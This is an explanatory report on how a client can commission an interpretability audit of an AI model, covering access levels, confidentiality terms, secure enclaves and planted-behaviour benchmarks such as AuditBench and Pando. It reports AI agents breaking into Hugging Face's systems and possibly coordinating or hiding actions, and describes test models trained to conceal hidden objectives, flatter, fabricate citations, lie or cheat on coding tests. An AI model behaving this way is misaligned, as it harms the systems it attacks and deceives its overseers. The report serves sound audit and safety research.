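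The argument for outside-the-box access is more practical. Code and documentation save the auditor from rebuilding what the developer already has, and internal test results show where further testing would add most. If training records show that the bank fine-tuned its assistant on past decisions by loan officers who were stricter with foreign applicants, the vendor would know to look for that pattern. Without the records, the vendor might find the pattern but be unable to trace its source.

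Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. They sort access into broad categories and place mechanistic interpretability at de facto white-box access or above. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, make finer distinctions, arguing that information from individual layers is enough for sparse autoencoders, steering and attribution patching (an approximation of activation patching that needs less compute). Tracing a circuit, a chain of components that together produce a behaviour, requires more access. An owner that refuses full access might therefore still agree to give access to one layer.

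### What outside evaluators have received

Few evaluators of leading closed models have had even that much access. Brundage and colleagues found that, by January 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Some received an unreleased model through an API, but rarely more than a few weeks before launch. The deepest access they knew of went to the US and British government institutes, METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models) and Apollo Research. It combined API testing with a few non-public documents, the model's written reasoning, versions that refused fewer requests, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Evaluators rarely or never received training data or model internals, so an outside interpretability audit of such a model was practically impossible.

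OpenAI's arrangement with METR for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was similar. METR (2026) lists the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software, answers to a questionnaire, and API access to both the final model and a "railfree" version. It does not list weights or activations.

In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated the break-in for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human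 researchers'. Access to more records would not have solved this problem without more time.

In the autumn, the developers began arranging for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the details of Faculty's access were not yet settled. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to thezvi's description of the agreements, Apollo Research will have four months with selected models, training checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), relevant training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will have six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

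Goodfire is the fourth assessor, and its work is the closest to an interpretability audit. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, but Mother Jones points out that Goodfire has not defined the "deep access" it says it will have. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them.

These agreements go well beyond what Brundage and colleagues found in January, particularly on training data and checkpoints, but are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI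 replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. A bank that rents an OpenAI model gains little from these agreements, because the assessors test OpenAI's safety claims, not how its models treat loan applicants.

### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues used simulated audits to measure how much deeper access improves an audit, which the arguments for such access do not show. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audit tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how much data it had and how many parameters it used. They then looked for combinations that gave the same score. If a probe with less access can match one with more access by using more data, an auditor can substitute one resource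 for the other.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | Detect an answer that the model gave to a different input | Detect whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
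| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In all three tasks, access began with the model's output, then expanded to include its raw scores or token probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

**Fairness.** The probe had to estimate

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data and gave them gaps of different sizes. They tested the probe on classifiers it had not been trained on. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and using more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough. Access to the hidden layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the main difficulty is averaging enough of them. The NTIA had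 similarly suggested that inputs and outputs may be enough to examine whether an application produces unlawfully discriminatory outcomes.

The result applies to a comparison of approval rates, which doesn't quite answer the bank's question. If foreign applicants have lower incomes on average, an assistant that ignores nationality can still produce a large gap in approval rates. A more accurate estimate of that gap also would not have revealed the racial signal inside Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model.

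In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to another input. As the substitute, the researchers used the closest input for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence. A probe given only the prediction scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. The raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The researchers suggest that the first layer still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. More data helped, up to about 100 queries per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

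For the bank, the equivalent would be a provider that recognises the auditor's applications and returns especially fair answers. Collecting more answers would not expose this, and access to internals would not expose it reliably, because the average gains from access bring the AUROC to only about 0.7.

The third task, detecting lies, used real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The models had to say whether statements were true or false, and in some cases hidden instructions told them to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

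The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. So 30 times as much data did not quite make up for one missing layer on average. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For Mistral, however, more data could make up for missing layers, and deeper layers continued to help.

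The trained probes scored much worse when the researchers tested them, without retraining, on new kinds of lie, in which models denied knowing an answer, chose a different answer under pressure or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models chose a different answer because the user had stated a harmful intention, the probes did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The likely reason is that the probes had learned details of the lies they were trained on. A high score on a vendor's own examples is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect a kind of deception the vendor did not think to include.

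All the audits in the study were simulations, and the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, far fewer than a loan application has. The third task used realistic models, but it relied on benchmark data and tested only one audit objective. The researchers also knew the correct answers, which an auditor usually doesn't. Each score depends on the probe designs they tried, and a better method might do more with the same resources. Their contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate how well a single audit would do.

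The study's most important limit for an interpretability audit is that its probes only read activations. It did not test patching or steering, which require changing activations as well as reading them. It therefore cannot show that one layer is enough to test the bank's internal claim, which is about what happens when the nationality signal changes.

### Choosing the least access that can answer the question

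More access exposes the owner to more risk and means higher fees and more negotiation for the client, so the client should ask only for the access the claim requires and be able to explain why it is needed. The following procedure starts from the claim.

1. **Write the claim and the result that would refute it.** Decide whether it concerns what the model does or how it does it. The 0.5% claim is about recommendations, and the steering claim is about internals.

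2. **For a claim about outputs, begin with black-box access.** Spend the budget on well-matched inputs. The bank's first 600 pairs require only 1,200 queries, and the results may refute the claim before anyone needs to negotiate for more.

3. **Consider whether the owner could give the auditor special answers.** If it could, and would benefit, the vendor can send the test applications through the bank's ordinary account, mixed with real ones, after the provider has agreed to testing in general but not to a date. If that is impossible, more queries will not help and the vendor should ask for token probabilities or activations.

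4. **For a claim about internals, list the operations each test needs.** A probe needs stored activations from one layer. Steering needs permission to add a direction at that layer and see the new recommendation. Patching needs permission to read and overwrite activations at many points, and a new sparse autoencoder needs activations from a large amount of text. The owner can run all of these on its own machines, so none of them requires the vendor to hold a copy of the weights.

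5. **Rehearse on a model that the vendor can inspect fully.** Add layers and data one at a time, and note when the results stop improving. Ask the owner for somewhat more than that, because the value of access differs between models.

6. **Ask for the relevant documents.** For the bank, these are a description of the training data, details of any filters and the results of earlier fairness tests. They may show that a test is unnecessary or that the vendor has overlooked a more likely source of bias.

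7. **If the owner refuses, change the claim.** A bank that can obtain only text can still find out how often nationality changes a recommendation. It should then remove any statement about the assistant's internals from the planned conclusion before the vendor begins work.

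## Keeping the model, the data and the method confidential

An interpretability audit brings together material that its holders would normally keep apart. If the bank rents its loan assistant, the provider has to give access to its model's internals, the bank has to supply applicants' files, and the vendor has to run tests that it would rather keep private.

### Who has what to protect

The owner's main secrets are the weights and the architecture, meaning how the model's layers are built and connected. Anyone who has both can run the model without the owner. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) points out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive, presumably because a competitor could estimate the number of parameters from it. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in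 ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic withheld technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how they differ between generations, along with the status of some internal research.

The bank has to protect the applicants' files and its instructions to the assistant, which may contain its lending policy. The applicants have the most personal information at stake but take no part in the negotiations. The vendor has a commercial reason to hide its tools and a scientific reason to hide its test inputs, because an owner that knows the inputs could train the model to pass the tests.

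An arrangement that protects one party can expose another. If the vendor works on the provider's machines, the weights stay there, but the provider may see the applications and the tests. If the provider sends the weights to the vendor, the tests stay private, but the provider has to disclose the weights.

### What activations reveal

A vendor might offer to take away only activations, on the grounds that they are lists of numbers and contain no names. But those numbers can give the names away. In most language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Someone who has the weights and the stored activations can therefore recover the text one token at a time. They try every token in the model's vocabulary in the first position, keep the one whose activations match, and move on to the second position. For a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and an application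 500 tokens long, this takes at most

250,000 × 500 = 125 million

trials, each of which runs the model on one extra token. Two different texts could in theory produce the same activations, but this is very unlikely when there are thousands of numbers to match.

An outsider who has a model's activations but not its weights can also learn a good deal. Rakuten's probe, for example, used activations to locate personal data in users' messages, although it did not show the content of that data. A probe trained on nationality would reveal the nationality itself, which is why an auditor would train one.

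The bank should therefore treat stored activations as copies of the applications. The vendor can delete them after use and keep only summaries, such as the average difference between foreign and domestic applicants. In an average over 4,000 people, each person's activations have a weight of only 1/4,000. Tlaie and Farrell also list differential privacy as a possible safeguard. This method adds random noise to a result so that the result would look almost the same with or without any one person's record. The noise makes small effects harder to measure, which is a problem if the bank's claim has a limit of 1%.

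Activations can expose the owner's secrets as well. Many components of a model multiply a list of activations *x* by a table of weights *W*:

*y* = *W* × *x*

A vendor that records enough pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W* as a set of simultaneous equations. If *x* contains 4,000 numbers, 4,000 suitable pairs are enough. An owner that lets a vendor capture activations at many points therefore has good reason to limit how many of those activations leave its machines. The output of a single layer, which is all a probe needs, reveals much less.

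### Five ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | What it hides | What the auditor gives up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the weights under a non-disclosure agreement | The tests, from the owner | Nothing | Securing the vendor's machines |
| Work on the owner's premises | The weights, from everyone outside the building | Time, private tests and often its own tools | Travel, supervision and the owner's computers |
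| Remote interface for approved experiments | Everything except the approved answers | The freedom to follow up a surprise at once | Staff time to review each experiment |
| Secure hardware | The weights from the vendor and the test inputs from the owner | Any operation outside the agreed program | Slower computation and specialist set-up |
| Cryptographic proofs | The weights and, in some designs, the inputs | Most experiments on a large model | Very heavy computation |

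**Transferring the weights.** The parties sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), the owner sends an encrypted copy of the model, and the vendor runs any test it likes before deleting the copy. This works for a model of any size if the vendor has enough computing power. It is also easy to abuse, since a model with 12 billion parameters takes up only 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a memory stick. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* argues that even with a signed agreement, it is almost impossible to control what people do with information once they have it. OpenMined has an interest in this argument because it develops PySyft, a rival arrangement, but it is true that an NDA only gives the owner grounds to sue after a leak. The vendor must also protect the copy from thieves, including, according to Tlaie and Farrell, nation-states.

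**Working on the owner's premises.** OpenMined compares on-site auditing to the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where approved researchers leave their electronics outside and analyse sensitive data on a secure computer. They go home without their results, and a member of staff reviews their code, runs it and sends them the output. An auditor of the loan assistant could work the same way, but the owner would see every test and control the timetable. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. METR's 2026 investigation at OpenAI shows that it is now feasible for at least some work, although METR examined records, not activations.

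**Running approved experiments remotely.** In OpenMined's version of this method, the owner loads the real model and data onto a server and gives the auditor fake versions of both. The auditor writes code that works on the fakes and submits it. If the owner approves it, the server runs the code on the real model and data, and the auditor downloads the results. For the bank, the fakes could be a small model with the same layer names and a hundred invented applications.

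This gives the auditor more freedom than a fixed set of queries, and nobody has to travel. However, the owner learns the method by reading the code, and each follow-up needs another approval. The reviewer must also be an expert, since a harmless-looking experiment could return enough activations to reconstruct some of the weights. OpenMined's tutorial demonstrates the approach on a log of users' conversations, which is far easier to handle than the internals of a large model, so it is weak evidence that the system is ready for an interpretability audit.

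**Using secure hardware.** A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its contents. The parties first agree on a program and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The enclave loads the program and produces a report of the hash, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation. Once both parties have checked the report, the owner sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The program runs inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results.

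Of the first four arrangements, only this one can hide both the weights from the vendor and the tests from the owner. It can also include a third party. OpenMined describes enclaves in which everyone who contributes data can veto its use, so the bank could supply applicants' files without showing them to the provider. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also have to read the program carefully, because attestation proves only that the agreed program ran, and that program might release too much or contain a mistake.

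McCann-Sayles and Verma, of Tinfoil, describe a trial that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran on Tinfoil's secure containers. Pour Demain's design lets an auditor capture activations, steer the model, calculate gradients, and see which parts of the model handle each token, but the list does not include activation patching. The trial used vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight GPUs. The security features slowed the work by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use.

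Those percentages leave out the slowdown from the interpretability software. To copy activations, vllm-lens switches off a shortcut that normally lets the GPU replay a recorded sequence of steps. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's detailed timings, one job took 0.445 seconds in normal use, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens and the security features. An audit inside the enclave therefore took nearly five times as long as ordinary use outside it. The builders expect to reduce some of this. Five times the computing time may be acceptable for a test on 1,200 applications, and the trial is good evidence that the method can run on a very large model. But Tinfoil sells the containers, and a speed test doesn't measure how well they would withstand an attack or whether a developer would trust them with its most valuable weights.

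**Proving the result cryptographically.** The owner publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that a given output came from those weights and a given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. Secure multi-party computation, a related method, lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. OpenMined suggests it for parties that do not trust enclaves.

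The difficulty is the amount of computation. A model like Gemma-3-12B does about 12 billion multiplications per token. For 1,200 applications of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to

12 billion × 1,000 × 1,200 ≈ 14 quadrillion

multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them. Patching at every layer would multiply the total again. For now, this is the least mature of the five arrangements for large models. A more realistic use is to prove one narrow fact, such as that the committed model really did approve a particular application.

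### Showing that the inspected model is the deployed one

Even if the vendor audits a model in an enclave and finds nothing wrong, the bank's applicants are dealing with another copy on the provider's ordinary servers. The provider may have changed that copy by mistake, to save money or to hide a fault. Attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, as McCann-Sayles and Verma write, but only if the auditors already know the correct weights' hash from another source.

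The strongest check compares hashes of the model's weights from three sources, which should all match. The owner records the hash of the deployed weights in the contract, the enclave reports the hash of the weights that the vendor tests, and the deployed service reports the hash of the weights it is running at random times during and after the audit. If the deployed service runs on ordinary hardware, the vendor has only the owner's assurance that the service's reports are correct.

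Providers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which completely changes the hash of the weights even if the model's answers hardly change. The contract should specify whether this requires a new audit. The hash also does not cover the instructions, the filters or the software that selects which model answers a request, so the bank needs a dated record of these as well.

Without secure hardware, the vendor can compare behaviour. It sends the same applications to the inspected copy and, through the bank's normal account, to the deployed service, then compares the recommendations and any token probabilities. Running the inspected copy twice shows how much variation to expect from the hardware alone. If the provider secretly sent 1% of requests to a different model whose answers were clearly distinguishable, the chance that 300 random requests would all miss it is

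0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 300 matches would be reasonable evidence against a substitution on that scale. They would not prove that the weights are identical, and the test is worthless if the provider can recognise the requests.

An auditor can also ask the owner for written assurances. In its 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of statements to confirm, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the relevant abilities, and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. METR also asked to interview employees who had not read the company's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

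Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible after all. An owner can give a wrong assurance in good faith, so the auditor should ask what the assurance is based on.

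### Goodfire's secrecy terms

Goodfire's standard agreement protects both sides' business information, trade secrets and confidential material from third parties, whether or not anyone has marked it confidential. It excludes information that was already public, or that the recipient already knew, rightfully got elsewhere or developed independently. This definition probably covers the bank's weights, instructions and application files, as well as Goodfire's unpublished methods.

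Each side may share the other's information only with its own employees who need it for the contract. This helps protect the bank's information from careless circulation at Goodfire. But supervisors, insurers and outside lawyers are not the bank's employees, so the bank may have to remove any description of Goodfire's confidential methods from the audit report before showing it to them. Either side may also disclose information to comply with a court order, a government order or another legal requirement. Before disclosing information because of an order, it must notify the other side in writing and make a reasonable effort to get a protective order, which limits who can see the information. A supervisor's informal request might not qualify for this exception.

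The duty of secrecy lasts five years from the first disclosure. For trade secrets, it continues beyond that for as long as the law protects them. The weights could well be a trade secret. An applicant's date of birth probably isn't, so if the bank first shared it in January 2027, Goodfire's contractual duty would end in January 2032. Data protection law may still apply after that, but the bank should ask for a duty that never expires for personal data.

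When the contract ends, each side must return the other's confidential information or destroy it and certify in writing that it has done so. The bank should specify that confidential information includes stored activations and any probes or sparse autoencoders trained on them. Goodfire also promises not to use customer data to train foundation models or "other generalized machine learning models" for anyone else's benefit. An autoencoder trained on one bank's model may not count as "generalized", so this promise might not cover it. Goodfire keeps the anonymised statistics it compiles from customers' use of its services.

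The remedies favour Goodfire. It can end the contract immediately if the bank breaches the secrecy terms, whereas the bank must give Goodfire 30 days to fix any correctable breach. More importantly, Goodfire excludes liability for any "breach of data or system security", so if thieves stole the bank's weights from Goodfire's servers, the bank might be unable to recover any of its losses. A bank should negotiate this exclusion before any other term, or keep its weights and applicants' files on its own machines.

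### Who may publish a bad finding

Suppose the bank has fine-tuned an open-weight model, and the vendor finds that the published original already contains a nationality signal that can turn approvals into refusals. Other lenders may be using the same model. The vendor would like to warn the developer, but under terms like Goodfire's the finding is probably the bank's confidential information, since it came from work on the bank's files and model. The bank could tell the developer itself if it leaves out the vendor's secrets, unless the limit to internal business purposes prevents this. But it may prefer to say nothing, because publication would invite questions about its past decisions.

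Goodfire's secrecy terms don't require either side to warn the model owner or the public. The law might, but AI safety laws are unlikely to. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report only "critical safety incidents", a category narrowly defined around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Even the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. A biased loan assistant would almost certainly fall outside the definition, and the duty to report belongs to the developer, not to the bank or the vendor. Lending or discrimination law may impose other duties, which the bank's lawyers should check before the audit begins.

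The parties should therefore agree on publication terms in the contract, before anyone knows the result. The bank could agree that the vendor will tell the model owner about a serious fault within, say, 30 days, and may publish a description after 90 days without naming the bank or its applicants. The contract could let the owner remove secrets but not conclusions, and let the vendor say where the owner removed something. If the owner wants a veto over publication, the vendor should at least be free to announce at the start that the audit is taking place, so that people would notice if no report appeared.

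### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR worked under a veto in early 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report on 11 February and marked the passages it planned to remove. The team discussed the report with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, asked more than two dozen questions and sent a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version.

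Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the report. METR assessed the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic's stated reason was intellectual property for four passages and public safety for the fifth. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic's interests without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm.

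This gives an outside reader a second opinion on whether the missing text matters, which a blacked-out page does not provide. The opinion covered only the five passages, though. Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. Some of that information led METR to soften or drop criticisms, so readers have to take METR's word that it justified those changes.

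A mutual NDA gave Anthropic the right to check METR's review before publication. METR could disclose any redactions, and reported rewording one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, which METR attributes to the arrangement still being a pilot. METR wants to limit future checks to redactions. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

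Some evidence suggests that the veto did not prevent criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was subject to the same veto, and it found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic allowed publication without redactions. However, METR agreed with the conclusion on the basis of other evidence, so this was a less severe test of the veto than a finding that the model was dangerous would have been.

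METR obtained different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies. No company had the right to approve the report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project without an announcement. A company that expected a bad result could therefore avoid it by withdrawing, which makes this arrangement hardly better for a vendor than giving the company a veto.

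### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed terms for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators were two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice in August, for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

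The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The terms excluded how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would help. A client could easily assume that an "independent investigation" covers these excluded topics too. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

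The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI used a simpler rule and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. METR checked this set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The bank's vendor could similarly check any applications that the bank selects by drawing a random sample from the bank's register and counting how many of those applications are in the file.

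METR was free from the outset to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

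These terms left METR's main findings intact, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their effect on the wording is harder to judge. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its drafting, editing and redaction. A vendor that hopes for more work from the same owner would have a similar worry, even with a formal right to publish.

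OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing how the agents would respond to a changed situation. METR could only study what they had already written. Losing access to the model would be worse for an interpretability audit, because nobody could then capture new activations, patch them or repeat an experiment that a reader disputes. The bank's contract should require the owner to keep an exact, working copy of the audited model in secure storage until the period for challenging the report has ended.

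## Testing whether the method can find a known problem

Suppose the vendor spends three weeks examining the loan assistant and reports no sign that nationality affects its recommendations. The bank can't tell from the report whether the assistant is free of the problem or the method cannot find it. The bank needs to know how often the method finds a problem that exists (its detection rate) and how often it reports a problem that doesn't (its false-alarm rate).

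These rates can't be measured on ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain which of them have the problem. A planted-behaviour test uses models for which the answer is known. Someone other than the auditor trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, checks that the model shows it, and gives the model to the auditor without saying what the behaviour is. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals. Testing a set of these models gives the detection rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires models without the problem, which many published tests leave out. Lan and colleagues recommend the same check for interpretability research in general, asking researchers to run each method on "null baselines", such as random models, and to report the cases where it fails.

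### One hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of pleasing its reward model, the system that scores replies during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it. The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

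The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, so comparing the teams cannot show how much of the success came from internal tools and how much from searching the data. If a vendor cites this result as evidence for looking inside models, the bank should ask whether the vendor will also have the assistant's training data.

The game also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human teams cannot play again once they know the answer.

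### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it, and they used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

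The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every set-up. The researchers compared chat alone with 12 set-ups that each added one tool, and ran every set-up 16 times on each model. At the end of each run, the agent named ten possible behaviours, and another model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right.

Several of the tools need only text. Prefilling forces the first words of the model's reply, user sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue a passage outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the answers at once. Petri, another text tool, holds and summarises conversations based on prepared scenarios.

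The internal tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activations would produce if they came from the last layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language.

| What the agent had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
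| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without the scaffold | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without access to the model's internals. Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. Goodfire had built the autoencoders for the original Llama model, not the altered versions. A vendor that trained new ones on each client's model might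 do better, but would have to demonstrate that.

The agent's success depended about as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A vendor that quotes a single detection rate should therefore say which models it comes from.

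The test behind these figures also favoured the agent, which knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. A successful run could therefore include nine wrong guesses. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

### Why a useful tool may not help the auditor

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers assessed their output separately, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

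One problem is that the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolding probably helped because the agent no longer had to write many good prompts itself.

The agent also followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of continuing with its own questions. On the easiest models, the agent's success rate was 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone. If the vendor steers the loan assistant towards honesty and it reports disliking foreign applicants, that claim needs checking against its actual recommendations.

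Even relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. An auditor could similarly see a feature for foreign universities in the loan assistant and not consider whether it affects approvals.

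Sparse autoencoders helped an agent detect that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two scaffolded text tools. A client should therefore ask for the detection rate of the whole audit, including the people or agents who interpret the output, rather than just a demonstration that the tool can display a relevant feature.

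### Trials with planted rules and biases

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests interpretability tools on 720 models that resemble a simple loan assistant. Each model reads ten named fields and answers yes or no to a question, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule that depends on one to four of the fields. The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation and some to cite the wrong fields. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In some trials, it also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten decisions.

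When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably improve it. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gradients tracked the fields that drove the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input. The same problem could arise with the loan assistant, since a nationality feature may be strong only because the application form mentions nationality.

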